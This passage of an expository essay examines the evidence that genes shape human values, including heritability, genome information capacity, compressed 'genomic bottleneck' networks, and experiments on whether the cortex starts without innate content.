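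The same account explains why parents have so little lasting effect on personality. A parent may praise a child a few times a day, can't see what the child is thinking, and can't be sure that the child enjoys the praise. A child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding might get that reward 3,000 times a day. Miller similarly suspected that reward circuits would resist outside influence, because other people would exploit any easy way to change what someone wants.

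Byrnes's explanation of heritable political views has a large gap. In his reply to Miller, he imagined a girl called Alice whose reward function makes her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas, but admitted that he did not know what sort of reward function could do that. He has shown that political views can be both heritable and learned, but explaining how would require describing such a reward function.

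Genes may also influence values without acting through rewards. A reader of the 2023 essay suggested that someone with genes for a small, weak body has more to fear from aggressive people and so might learn to be more anxious. *Heritability: Five Battles* repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks. If a society despised red-haired children and denied them food and schooling, genes for red hair would correlate with low IQ scores, and a twin study would correctly count this effect as heritability.

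Miller also cited brain scans and gene-expression data, which show genetic influence on the connections between regions of the cortex and on the fatty insulation around its nerve fibres. He thought this contradicted the claim that the cortex starts out random. Turner and Byrnes replied that they had meant only the fine connections within each region.

Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, argue that heritability is of little value except in very rare cases, because it does not show what causes a trait or how the trait develops. That seems too strong. The heritability of values is good evidence against the view that people are born with identical drives and differ only because of upbringing, though neither Byrnes nor the shard theorists hold that view.

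Heritability can't show whether genes build the motives that everybody shares. Genes build arms, but the number of arms a person has is barely heritable, because most of the variation comes from accidents. An innate circuit for recognising kin would also be barely heritable if everybody had it. Miller himself noted that behaviour genetics explains differences between people and not how traits develop, which limits how much it can count against a theory about development.

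The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides argued that complex adaptations are nearly universal. If so, heritable differences in values are unlikely to arise because some people have a complex psychological mechanism that others lack. They more likely come from many small differences in how strongly shared mechanisms respond, such as how rewarding people find company or how unpleasant they find risk. Byrnes and Turner could accept this explanation without changing their theories.

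### Heritability and age

Miller thought the way heritability changes with age was strong evidence against shard theory. He reasoned that if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience did everything afterwards, heritability should fall as children grow up. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He also cited a study in which the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. Other heritable traits, such as mate preferences, voting and parenting styles, appear only later in life.

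Byrnes replied that he would expect a rise. Alice will not become an authoritarian as a child if nobody around her argues for authoritarianism. By adulthood she will have met more people and read more, so she will have had a chance to encounter the arguments that appeal to her. He added that the reward function also changes as the body matures, most obviously at puberty, and that this change is not learning.

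Heritability can rise with age even if the effects of genes don't change. In an invented example, genes contribute 20 units of variance to some attitude among ten-year-olds, the home contributes 60 and everything else contributes 20, so heritability is 20/100, or 20%. If the home's contribution falls to 10 units by the age of forty and nothing else changes, heritability rises to 20/50, or 40%.

Heritability is well established to rise with age for intelligence, but not for traits in general. Polderman and colleagues found that, across all the traits they collected, heritability and the effect of shared surroundings both fell after adolescence. Miller's own sources show a slight fall for personality. The averages across all traits come from separate studies of different age groups, not from following the same people through life. Still, they make it hard to use the change in heritability with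 age as a test. Byrnes's account predicts a rise when people gain more freedom to suit themselves, but adults also have more varied lives than children, which would push heritability down. The evidence counts against any theory in which genes stop mattering at birth, but Byrnes and the shard theorists don't hold such a theory.

### What Miller and Turner still dispute

By the end of their exchange, Miller said that he and Turner seemed to agree on most points. They agreed that selection has shaped human motives, that genes influence adult values and that experience plays a part in the process. They still disagreed about how much the mechanism of development limits what selection can achieve.

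Miller thinks limited genetic information does little to constrain adaptation, because animals are so well suited to their circumstances. Turner answered with a made-up example about frogs. Suppose adult frogs learn to recognise a dangerous kind of undercurrent that no simple innate detector could pick up. Selection might be unable to make frogs fear that undercurrent in particular. It might instead make them avoid a whole class of ponds, or have no effect. A biologist would see an animal with many excellent adaptations and probably never notice the missing one.

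This is a good reply to Miller's argument from successful adaptations, which are much easier to notice than missing ones. But it makes Turner's limit hard to test. To support the limit, someone would have to find a danger that animals understand, that has killed them for many generations, and that they still have no specific tendency to fear.

They also disagreed about where to start. Miller distinguished two kinds of blank-slate theory: mechanistic ones, which emphasise how little genes can wire in directly, and functional ones, which leave out what a motive evolved to do. He thought shard theory was somewhat blank-slate in the first sense and more so in the second. Evolutionary psychologists begin by asking what problem a behaviour solved, and Miller was unwilling to give up a method that had worked for thousands of species because of an argument about neurons. Turner was asking about the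 mechanism, which a list of evolved functions would not explain.

Miller and Turner could both be right about fear of snakes. A commenter on *Heritability: Five Battles* described research suggesting that people are born with a tendency to pay attention to snakes rather than a fear of them. Someone who keeps noticing snakes has more chances to see one do something alarming, or to remember a warning about them. Miller could call the whole process an adaptation for avoiding snakebite, and Turner could say that the genes supplied only a bias in what the child looks at. A crude detector could pick out a snake by its shape, but death and justice have no shape to detect, so Miller would need to find some other early cue to explain them in the same way.

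## How much a genome can specify

Any innate detector takes up space in the genome, even one that only recognises a snake by its shape. According to the capacity argument, the genome has far too little space to specify most of the brain. The number behind this argument is easy to check and basically right, but its implications are much less clear. Scientists have used it to argue both that genes control very little behaviour and that they control most of it.

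### The cost of synapses and the cost of drives

The human genome has 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which can hold two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Much of this DNA probably does nothing useful. Biologists estimate how much matters by looking for stretches that selection has preserved, which have changed less than they would have if changes there did no harm. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put the share of human DNA under detectable selection at less than 15%, and the study they cite for this gives 8.2%. A tenth of the genome would hold about 78 megabytes, which would have to include the information for building the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

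Now suppose the genome contained a list of every connection in the brain. For each of 10¹⁴ synapses, the list would have to name the neuron on the receiving side. Picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits (log₂ of 86 billion), so the list would need

10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

or 450 terabytes. This is nearly 600,000 times as much as the whole genome can hold. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, does the same calculation with slightly rounder numbers and says that the genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small. His figures actually give a factor of about half a million, but nothing important depends on the difference.

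Neurons mostly connect to others nearby, so a more careful estimate might assume that each one's partners come from only 10,000 neighbours. Naming a partner then takes 13 bits, and the list of connections is still about 200,000 times too long to fit in the genome. Even a single bit per synapse would fill 16,000 genomes.

A genome does have room to list every connection in a very small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Naming one neuron in 302 takes just over 8 bits, so listing all the connections takes about 58,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. Zador notes that worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

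Innate drives take far less information to specify than a wiring diagram. Suppose the human genome contains 1,000 reward rules and each takes 1,000 bits. Nobody has measured how many bits a drive needs, so the figure of 1,000 bits is an assumption, but not an especially low one. A thousand bits can hold 125 characters of text, or a crude black-and-white picture 31 dots wide and 31 high. The whole list would take a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is about 1/6,000 of the genome and 1/600 of the tenth under selection. If each rule took a hundred times as many bits, the list would take 12.5 megabytes. That would be a sixth of the DNA under selection, which is a large share for rewards but not obviously impossible.

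### The "gene shortage"

Early versions of the capacity argument counted genes instead of bits. The biologist Paul Ehrlich presented one at a symposium in March 2000, shortly before the first drafts of the human genome appeared. In the published version, *Intervening in evolution* (2001), he compared roughly 30,000 genes with at least 100 trillion synapses, or more than a billion synapses per gene. He called this a "gene shortage" and concluded that the environment and culture must determine much of the brain's wiring.

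Ehrlich applied this directly to values. He thought that natural selection had probably given people a capacity for empathy, but that what they consider right or wrong comes almost entirely from culture. His better evidence was that slavery was considered ethically acceptable a couple of centuries ago, and genes can't have changed fast enough to explain why most people now reject it. This is a strong argument about particular moral beliefs, and it doesn't depend on how many genes people have.

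Ehrlich and Feldman (2003), in *Genes and Cultures*, also compared humans with fruit flies. Humans have only about three times as many genes as flies, yet they get married, found charities and build hydrogen bombs. Ehrlich and Feldman found it hard to attribute all this to a few additional genes.

This comparison is flawed because the number of genes is a very poor guide to how much an animal's behaviour depends on its genes. Steven Pinker, an evolutionary psychologist, made this point in *The Blank Slate* with the example of the roundworm. It has roughly 18,000 genes, fewer than a human, but they fix its nervous system almost neuron by neuron.

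In the short essay *How can a small number of genes build a complex mental machine?* (2002), the psychologist Gary Marcus answers this question with Richard Dawkins's comparison of DNA to a recipe. A recipe gives steps for baking a cake without describing each crumb. Similarly, genes give instructions for processes such as cell division and migration, which many cells carry out, without describing each neuron.

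Genes also switch one another on. Marcus's example is *pax-6*, a gene that starts a cascade of about 2,500 others that together build an eye. When the biologist Walter Gehring artificially activated it on a fruit fly's antenna, the fly grew an extra eye there. Once a genome contains the instructions for an eye, specifying another one somewhere else takes very little extra information. The same presumably applies to drives. Most of the information needed for a new drive might already be in the genome if the animal has the sense organ, the cell types and the reward signal for other reasons.

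Combinations of genes increase this effect. If 20 genes can each be on or off in a cell, they can distinguish about a million kinds of cell (2²⁰). This is one way to understand a line from Marcus's later book, quoted in Goodreads' *The Birth of the Mind Quotes*, that a new gene's effect may be "not linear, but exponential". Combining genes lets a short instruction pick out one type of cell among very many without adding any bits to the genome.

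Marcus also describes indigo buntings, which navigate by the stars even though no genome could hold a star atlas. The ecologist Stephen Emlen raised some of them in a planetarium. Birds that saw a normal sky oriented themselves normally, and birds that never saw stars pointed in random directions. A third group grew up under a false sky that turned around the star Betelgeuse, and they behaved as if Betelgeuse marked north. So the birds seem to inherit a rule, roughly "north is the point that the sky turns around", and learn the rest by watching the sky. A human drive could work similarly. A rule that makes a baby grow attached to whoever regularly feeds and holds it would be far shorter than a description of its mother.

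Ehrlich and Feldman considered the possibility that a few genes could shape many behaviours, but argued that it would still be hard to change one behaviour alone by changing genes. They compared development to a mountain stream that spreads into a delta on the plain. The stream determines the whole delta, but it is hard to move just one branch by changing the stream, and easy to do it by throwing rocks into that branch. Likewise, they thought, experience can change one behaviour at a time, but a mutation that made women keener on rich men would probably disturb a lot of other behaviour, because most genes have several effects.

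This objection is more interesting than the one based on the gene count. If every genetic change had a dozen side effects, a genome of any length would be hard to improve, so the objection doesn't depend on how much a genome can store. But the burrows of deer mice show that it can't be true of behaviour in general.

### Yudkowsky's limit of 25 megabytes

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much of the genome could be meaningful, given the rate of copying errors. In mammals, about one DNA letter in 100 million changes by mistake in each generation. Most changes to meaningful DNA are harmful, and the genome will decay unless selection removes them as fast as they appear.

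He then assumed that each harmful mutation causes one death. A mutation that always kills disappears with its first carrier. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 animals before one dies of it, but it also ends up causing one death. If this is right, preserving a meaningful letter takes the same amount of selection whether the letter matters a lot or a little.

The number of deaths is limited because the species has to survive. If two parents have 16 children and only two live to reproduce, selection picks one child in eight, which Yudkowsky counts as three bits (log₂ 8). For mammals he assumed about one bit per generation, with half the young dying or failing to breed. With 100 million meaningful letters, each child would have about one new harmful mutation, roughly as many as these deaths could remove. At two bits per letter, that makes 25 megabytes. He concluded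 that even the brain's core learning algorithms must fit within that limit.

Yudkowsky checked the result with a simulation in which each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half survived. The simulated population could maintain far more information than he had calculated. Another contributor, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and reported that the amount grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a note to the post saying that his calculation had failed and that people should not cite it.

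A later summary on LessWrong explains the mistake. One death can remove many mutations, because the animals that die tend to carry the most. Suppose the average animal carries 10,000 slightly harmful mutations. Sexual reproduction shuffles them at random, so the number per animal has a standard deviation of about 100 (the square root of 10,000). If the half with more mutations dies, the average among the survivors falls by about 80. Selection can therefore offset about 80 new mutations per child, rather than the one that Yudkowsky's argument allowed.

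The inverse square follows from this. Let G be the number of meaningful letters, μ the error rate and f the fraction of letters that are faulty at any time. Each child gets μG new errors, and selection removes roughly √(fG), so the two balance when

μG ≈ √(fG), which gives G ≈ f/μ²

If μ is 10⁻⁸ and 1% of the letters are faulty, G is 10¹⁴, or more than 30,000 times the length of the human genome. This figure is certainly too high, because the simulation assumed that the harm from different mutations adds up and that the least fit animals always die, whereas real animals often die by bad luck. The simulation shows that the derivation of 25 megabytes was wrong, but not that the genome contains more than 25 megabytes of useful information.

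One commenter also objected that a genome can copy, reverse and modify long stretches of itself, so a few selected changes might produce a lot of functional DNA. Yudkowsky agreed that useful DNA could appear faster this way, but replied that selection would still have to protect each letter from errors afterwards. That is correct, but his calculation of how many letters selection could protect was wrong.

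Even if the figure of 25 megabytes were right, it would matter less for human drives than it seems to, because 25 megabytes could hold the hypothetical list of 1,000 reward rules 200 times over.

### How fast selection can add information

Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They measure the information in a genome by comparing what evolves under selection with what would evolve without it:

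D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u)/φ(u)]

Here ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection, and φ(u) is its probability without. If selection fixes one letter that would otherwise have been random, D is two bits. If two variants of a gene would be equally common by chance, and selection makes one twice as common as the other, D is only about 0.08 bits. Many such small amounts can add up. In one simulation, 1,000 places in the genome held slightly more than this on average, for a total of 88 bits.

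The limit concerns how much D can grow in one generation:

gain ≤ k × N × C

N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction with selection on both parents. C measures how unequal the animals' chances of reproducing are. If half of them have no offspring and the other half have twice the average number, C is one bit. Older work suggested that the gain could be no more than about C, which is the source of Yudkowsky's figure of one bit per generation. The new limit is up to 2N times as high, or 20,000 times as high in a population of 10,000.

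A population can approach the higher limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection wastes much of its effect on making a variant spread quickly, because only the final result adds information. In the extreme case, where only carriers of one new variant reproduce, the gain falls to the old limit.

Hledík and colleagues illustrate the limit with a population of 10,000 and a C of just 0.03, which gives 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier adaptations.

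The result limits how quickly information can accumulate but sets no general limit on how much a genome can keep. Hledík and colleagues looked for a comparable limit on maintenance and did not find one. They also give reasons not to treat the selected tenth of the genome as an exact measure of its information. That DNA probably holds less than two bits per letter, because different sequences often do the same job, but the remaining DNA might hold a good deal of information in many slight preferences, each too weak to detect on its own.

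The speed of selection matters most for drives that only humans have. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps 250,000 generations ago. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 250,000 bits since then, enough for at most 250 reward rules of 1,000 bits each. That would be a real restriction, because changes to human bodies would have used some of the same bits. At 600 bits per generation, there would be room for 150,000 rules. These numbers are upper limits, not estimates of how many drives evolved, but the general limit doesn't rule out thousands. Other mammals also have hunger, fear and parental care, so those drives had much longer to evolve.

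### Zador and the genomic bottleneck

Zador, a neuroscientist, agrees with Ehrlich that no mammal's genome can list its synapses, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He infers that genes must contain compressed rules for wiring the brain, and that these rules account for most animal behaviour. He calls the need for compression the "genomic bottleneck".

His main evidence is that animals can do things they have had too little time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, a squirrel jumps between trees within months, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. An animal that is nearly competent at birth will also tend to outcompete one that needs a month of practice to reach the same level, so selection favours innate ability where it can evolve. Learning is worth the delay when the details vary. For example, a fruit-eating animal could be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it would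 have to learn where the local groves are.

Some wiring rules are extremely short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Zador gives a more surprising example, "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", which picks out a very complicated network in a few words. But that network still has to be found, and the obvious way is to train one by rewarding it for winning. A genome that used a rule like this would specify a learning system and a reward, which is what Byrnes thinks genomes do.

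Zador also suggests that the bottleneck is useful. A small genome has no room for the accidental details of one environment, so it can pass on only wiring rules that work in a fairly wide range of environments. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as a human's, which suggests that human genomes could have grown if extra length had been valuable. Even a genome of that size would be about 15,000 times too short to list the synapses in a human brain.

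Zador's most striking example of complicated innate behaviour in mammals is the burrowing of deer mice. Oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and a second tunnel for escape, while a closely related species digs a short burrow without an escape tunnel. He reports that mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. The work he cites is by the biologist Hopi Hoekstra and her colleagues, who also crossed the two species and traced the difference to a few regions of the genome. Separate regions affected the length of the entrance tunnel and whether there was an escape tunnel.

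This is good evidence against Ehrlich and Feldman's comparison with a delta. Selection evidently changed one feature of the burrow without changing the others, and needed only a few regions of DNA to do so. Human mating preferences may be harder to change one at a time, but no general rule prevents it.

The fostering experiments show that the young mice don't copy their mothers, but they are weaker evidence against other kinds of learning. A mouse might still have an innate urge to keep digging, or might find it rewarding to be in a long tunnel, and learn by practice how to make one. Byrnes's imaginary bird learns its song in much the same way.

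Byrnes objects in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* that Zador never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ greatly in how much they learn. The objection seems right. Zador's examples of spiders and colts show that some part of the brain works at birth, and Byrnes would agree that a colt's brainstem does. Zador also calls humans an outlier, because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Most animal behaviour could therefore be innate even if most of the human brain learns from scratch.

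### Artificial brains from small genomes

Zador and three colleagues later tested whether compressed rules can produce a network that works before it learns anything. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), they used one artificial neural network as the "brain" and a much smaller one as its "genome".

Each unit in the brain network had a label of ten binary digits, a bit like the combination of surface molecules that marks a type of neuron. The genome network took the labels of two units and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Doing this for every pair produced a complete brain network. Shuvaev and colleagues trained that network briefly on a task, adjusted the genome network so that it came closer to reproducing the improved connections, and then built a new brain network from it. For the simplest task, recognising handwritten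 digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times.

The table gives some of the results from Shuvaev and colleagues. Guessing would be right 10% of the time in each case.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any learning | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

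Shuffling the connection strengths that the genome had produced for recognizing digits reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so the genome had specified where the strong connections should go as well as how many there should be. The method worked even better for the video game *BeamRider*, where a genome about 3,500 times smaller than the brain produced nearly perfect play from the first game.

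The compressed genomes were less consistently useful for new tasks. One that had evolved for digits made learning to recognise clothes slightly harder, as if the network first had to forget the digits. A genome for photographs helped with learning to recognise images of house numbers as much as copying the full network would have, with 92 times fewer parameters. The benefit came from the layers nearest the input. The last two layers, which had specialised in the original categories, slowed learning.

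Compression also improved the behaviour of a simulated cheetah rewarded for running forward. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled or slid on their backs. Those built from a compressed genome ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. This supports Zador's idea that a small genome leaves out accidental details, although the compression was only about fivefold.

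Zador argued in 2019 that innate wiring lets animals learn very quickly. The networks with a genome started at a higher level on the photographs, but then improved at the same rate as networks that had reached that level by training. Innate ability and fast learning may therefore need separate explanations.

Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge a large biological flaw in their experiments. The experiments fed what each brain learned back into the genome, which real evolution can't do. The results therefore show that small genomes can specify capable brains, but not that natural selection would find those genomes. The compression is also modest compared with the factor of several hundred thousand in humans. Larger brains may allow more compression, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label.

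Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, used rules closer to those of real development. In their model, each gene is most active at one point in a sheet of neurons and less active further away. The strength of a connection depends on which genes are active in the two neurons and on how those genes' products interact:

W = X O Xᵀ

X records how active each gene is in each neuron, O records how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection, and W is the resulting wiring. In the version where neurons have positions in space, each gene needs only three numbers (two for its centre and one for its spread), so a bigger sheet of neurons doesn't need a bigger genome. With about 4,000-fold compression, a network classified more than 80% of handwritten digits correctly without further training.

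Some of this success comes from the task, because handwritten digits are easy enough that many kinds of short description work. Barabási and colleagues compared their rules with a method that combines random patterns and has no biological basis, and the two performed about equally well for this larger network.

Both sets of results help to estimate how much information an innate detector needs. The smallest digit-recognising genome of Shuvaev and colleagues had 613 numbers. At 32 bits each, that is about 20,000 bits, or twenty times the 1,000 bits assumed earlier for a reward rule. A thousand detectors of this size would take about 2.5 megabytes, or 3% of the selected DNA. The genome of Barabási and colleagues had only about 155 numbers, or 5,000 bits. Real genes don't store 32-bit numbers, so these are only rough comparisons, but they suggest that even fairly elaborate detectors would fit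 in the genome. However, all of these detectors respond to raw images at a fixed location. Attaching a drive to a concept that a child has yet to learn would take more than space in the genome.

### What the limit rules out

The capacity argument rules out a genetic blueprint that names every synapse in the human brain, and it means that genes can produce only a tiny fraction of all conceivable wiring diagrams. With 6.2 billion bits, there are at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion different genomes, while the number of possible diagrams is about 2 to the power of 3.6 million billion. But evolution needs only some diagrams that work and that a short set of instructions can produce.

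Learning doesn't necessarily supply everything the genome leaves out. Growth can produce a lot of detail by itself. In episode 124 of the podcast *Brain Inspired*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger says that describing a finished brain bit by bit would take a great deal of information, while growing one would take very little, although nobody could predict the result without letting it grow. Chance can also fill in details. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the mushroom body, which handles learned smells.

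Byrnes uses genome size mainly to argue that some of the brain's wiring is random. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which are tiny neurons, and he finds it hard to believe that the genome dictates the exact inputs of each. Even one bit per cell would take eight genomes to store. He thinks the fine wiring there is random, and that later stages therefore have to learn which of the resulting signals are useful. This conclusion depends on what those cells do as well as on the arithmetic. In a discussion of how complicated the brain's learning algorithm could be, he said he did not consider genome size the strongest argument.

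Limited capacity is even weaker evidence that people have few innate drives. Byrnes and Cannell expect the human reward function to need thousands of lines of pseudocode, which would fit easily in the genome. At 60 characters a line, 5,000 lines would take 300 kilobytes, less than half a percent of the selected DNA. The size of the genome therefore gives no real support to Turner's claim that the innate machinery is simple, or to the idea that people have only a few dozen drives. If people do have only a few dozen, the reason must be something other than lack of space, perhaps that useful detectors are hard to build or that learning makes more drives unnecessary.

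## Whether the cortex begins without useful content

The compressed artificial networks of Shuvaev and colleagues worked before they had learned anything, so a small genome could in principle give the cortex useful content too. Byrnes thinks evolution never did this, and that the cortex does no better than chance until it learns. Refuting him would require finding a cortical output that helps the animal and that no earlier learning, before or after birth, could have produced.

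It is hard to show that a newborn's cortex already has useful content. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes recommends checking that a newborn really does what people report, that it could not have learned to do it, and that the cortex is responsible. His example is the claim, made in two respected books on infancy, that newborns copy an adult who sticks out her tongue. But newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may do it in response to anything interesting.

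### What a chick could learn in the egg

The zoologist Konrad Lorenz regarded movements such as a chick's pecking soon after hatching as instincts that an animal inherits and does not have to learn. In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that a chick already has a developmental history when it hatches. He relied on the work of Zing-Yang Kuo, a Chinese psychologist who had made windows in eggshells and watched the embryos grow.

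Kuo reported that from about the third day, the heartbeat pushes the embryo's head up and down, because the head rests on the chest. The embryo then starts to nod when something touches it. Later it opens and closes its bill as it nods, and by about the tenth day it swallows the fluid that these movements force into its throat. Pecking combines the same movements. Lehrman thought that calling pecking innate discouraged people from finding out how it develops.

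Lorenz replied in 1965 that all bird embryos have a beating heart, but only some kinds of bird peck after hatching. For example, young songbirds gape for food and ducklings dabble. He concluded that a chick's genes must supply the information that suits its movements to its food.

Later work counted against Kuo's explanation of pecking. In the 1960s Viktor Hamburger and his colleagues found that chick embryos begin to move days before touch can trigger a reflex. When they removed the parts of the spinal cord that receive sensation from the legs, the legs still moved much as usual until about the fifteenth day. Touch and the heartbeat therefore do not start these movements. But Gilbert Gottlieb, who had worked with Kuo, found good evidence in ducks that experience before hatching can matter. Newly hatched ducklings normally prefer a mallard mother's call to a chicken's. Gottlieb muted some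 embryos and kept them from hearing other ducklings, and after hatching they did not reliably prefer the mallard's call.

A human fetus can learn from sounds and its own movements. Byrnes adds that waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before birth, and that the visual cortex might learn from these waves as if they were pictures.

This makes his hypothesis harder to refute, because he can attribute almost anything the cortex does at birth to learning in the womb. A commenter on his post asked whether the brain is supposed to be "randomly initialized" when its first synapses form, after it has removed its surplus synapses, or at birth. The commenter argued that the brain builds its circuits and refines them at the same time, so the division between the two is a matter of taste.

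For the argument about values, it may not matter much whether genes wire a feature directly or produce the activity that trains it. If genes produce the retinal waves, and the waves train the same edge detectors in every baby, evolution can rely on those detectors almost as if it had wired them directly.

### Newborn behaviour and the brainstem

Byrnes quotes two reviews to support his view that the brainstem and hypothalamus run newborn behaviour. John Morton and Mark Johnson wrote in 1991 of accumulating evidence that mechanisms below the cortex mainly control how newborns perceive and move. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph went further in 2023, arguing that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. They also thought that child development researchers had often credited the cortex with things the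 brainstem does.

If they are right, a newborn's movements can't provide the counterexample. The newborn cortex could still have useful content. It might already distinguish one kind of object from another but have no working connection to the muscles, so researchers also need to look at activity inside the cortex.

### Uniform cortex and rewired ferrets

Byrnes argues from anatomy that the whole cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, although different areas handle vision, language and planning. Some areas have three layers of cells and others six, and a 2016 study distinguished 180 areas. But the three-layered and six-layered types change gradually from one to the other, which two unrelated programs could not do. Byrnes compares this to gradually removing units from some layers of an artificial neural network, which can still learn at every step.

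He infers that areas of the cortex do different things because they learned from different inputs and training signals, much as engineers can train one type of network to produce text, images or music. He says he can't see how else a uniform cortex could do so many things.

Two artificial networks of identical design can do different things because their weights differ, whatever process set those weights. A uniform cortex could therefore contain innate knowledge if genes could set some of its connection strengths. A compressed genome can set the weights in small artificial networks, but nobody has shown that real genes do the same in the cortex.

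Experiments on ferrets provide more direct evidence that one area of cortex can do another's job. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, which then carried visual signals to the auditory cortex. In 2000 they reported that cells there had come to respond to lines at particular angles, and that cells with similar preferences lay near each other, though less neatly than in normal visual cortex. In a second experiment, they rewired one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights.

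Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) point out in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* that after such rewiring, the auditory cortex still processes the new signals according to its own inherent organisation. The ferret results are strong evidence that genes don't restrict this area to sound, but weaker evidence that it starts with no content, because months of new input could have overridden weak innate tendencies.

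### Where the cell types are

Atlases of cell types indirectly support Byrnes. Researchers make them by measuring which genes are active in each of many cells and grouping similar cells together. The mouse atlas that Marblestone cites in Asterisk sorts more than four million cells into about 5,000 groups, and a disproportionate number of those groups come from below the cortex. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published a human atlas in the same year, 2023. They sampled more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three donors, sorted them into 461 groups, and found especially diverse neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain.

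This fits Marblestone's idea that the learning parts of the brain need fewer kinds of cell, but we can infer little from cell types about what the connections between cells contain. An artificial network, for example, has the same kinds of unit before and after training.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Adult macaques have several patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects, in much the same places in each animal. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (2017) describes scans of four infant macaques, two of them scanned often between ten days and more than two years of age. The infants did not have face patches at birth, even though faces matter so much to monkeys that an innate face area would have been unsurprising. The patches emerged gradually over the first five or six months.

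Age alone could explain this, since a patch might mature late without any learning. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, separated age from experience by raising three macaques that hardly ever saw a face. Their caretakers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys, whom they could still hear and smell. The three had toys and plenty of human company. Four other macaques grew up normally.

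All seven monkeys then looked at pictures while a scanner measured their brain activity. The normal monkeys consistently had four or five face patches. The monkeys raised without faces had weak, unreliable responses to faces or none at all. But they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their hand areas were larger, averaging 311 cubic millimetres compared with 202 in the normal monkeys. So the deprivation had affected responses to faces in particular and had not damaged the visual cortex in general.

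One objection is that the monkeys started with an innate face area that withered from lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues answer that nobody has found such an area at birth, or any genetic marker for one, and that an innate area that appears only in animals that see faces would be very hard to distinguish from a learned one. This is a good answer, but the experiment can't entirely exclude withering, and three monkeys is a small sample.

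Researchers disagree more about whether monkeys are born with a preference for looking at faces. When shown 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, each normal monkey looked more at the faces, while each monkey raised without seeing faces looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces turn out to be important. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, takes the opposite view. It cites evidence that Japanese macaques still preferred faces after several months without seeing any, and work on three-week-old rhesus macaques that supports the same conclusion.

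Arcaro and colleagues had already objected that the Japanese macaques' preference for looking at faces was not statistically significant. But they did not show faces to their own deprived monkeys until the animals were at least 90 days old, so they might have missed an early preference that later faded. Byrnes could accept such a preference if it came from the brainstem.

A cortical area that responds to faces doesn't necessarily contain innate knowledge of them, or even depend on having seen them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained an image-recognition network after removing every picture with a face in it. Some parts of the network still became selective for faces, though less so than with ordinary training, and the network could tell faces apart without a significant loss of accuracy. Training on other objects was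 apparently enough to produce both results.

### Maps at birth and categories at two months

The cortex is already highly organized at birth. Arcaro and Livingstone review evidence that the visual cortex of newborn monkeys and humans contains maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring points in the field activate neighbouring points on the cortex. These maps extend into the regions that will later contain face patches. Chemical gradients lay down the first maps before birth, and spontaneous activity such as retinal waves refines them. In the 2017 experiment, the monkeys raised without seeing faces had normal maps, which correlated at 0.82 with those of the other monkeys.

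From the start, the areas of these maps that represent the centre of gaze also respond better to small, curved shapes, and the areas that represent the edges of vision respond better to large, straight ones. Arcaro and Livingstone think this explains why face patches form where they do. Faces are full of curves and monkeys look straight at them, so the central part of the map receives the most input from faces.

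A map is compatible with learning from scratch because it determines where signals go, which Byrnes counts as architecture. A preference for curves or edges is harder to fit into his view. The commenter who asked about initialisation pointed out that cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids researchers have kept shut. Edges have been visible for as long as eyes have existed, so the commenter saw no reason why evolution would make every animal learn about them from scratch.

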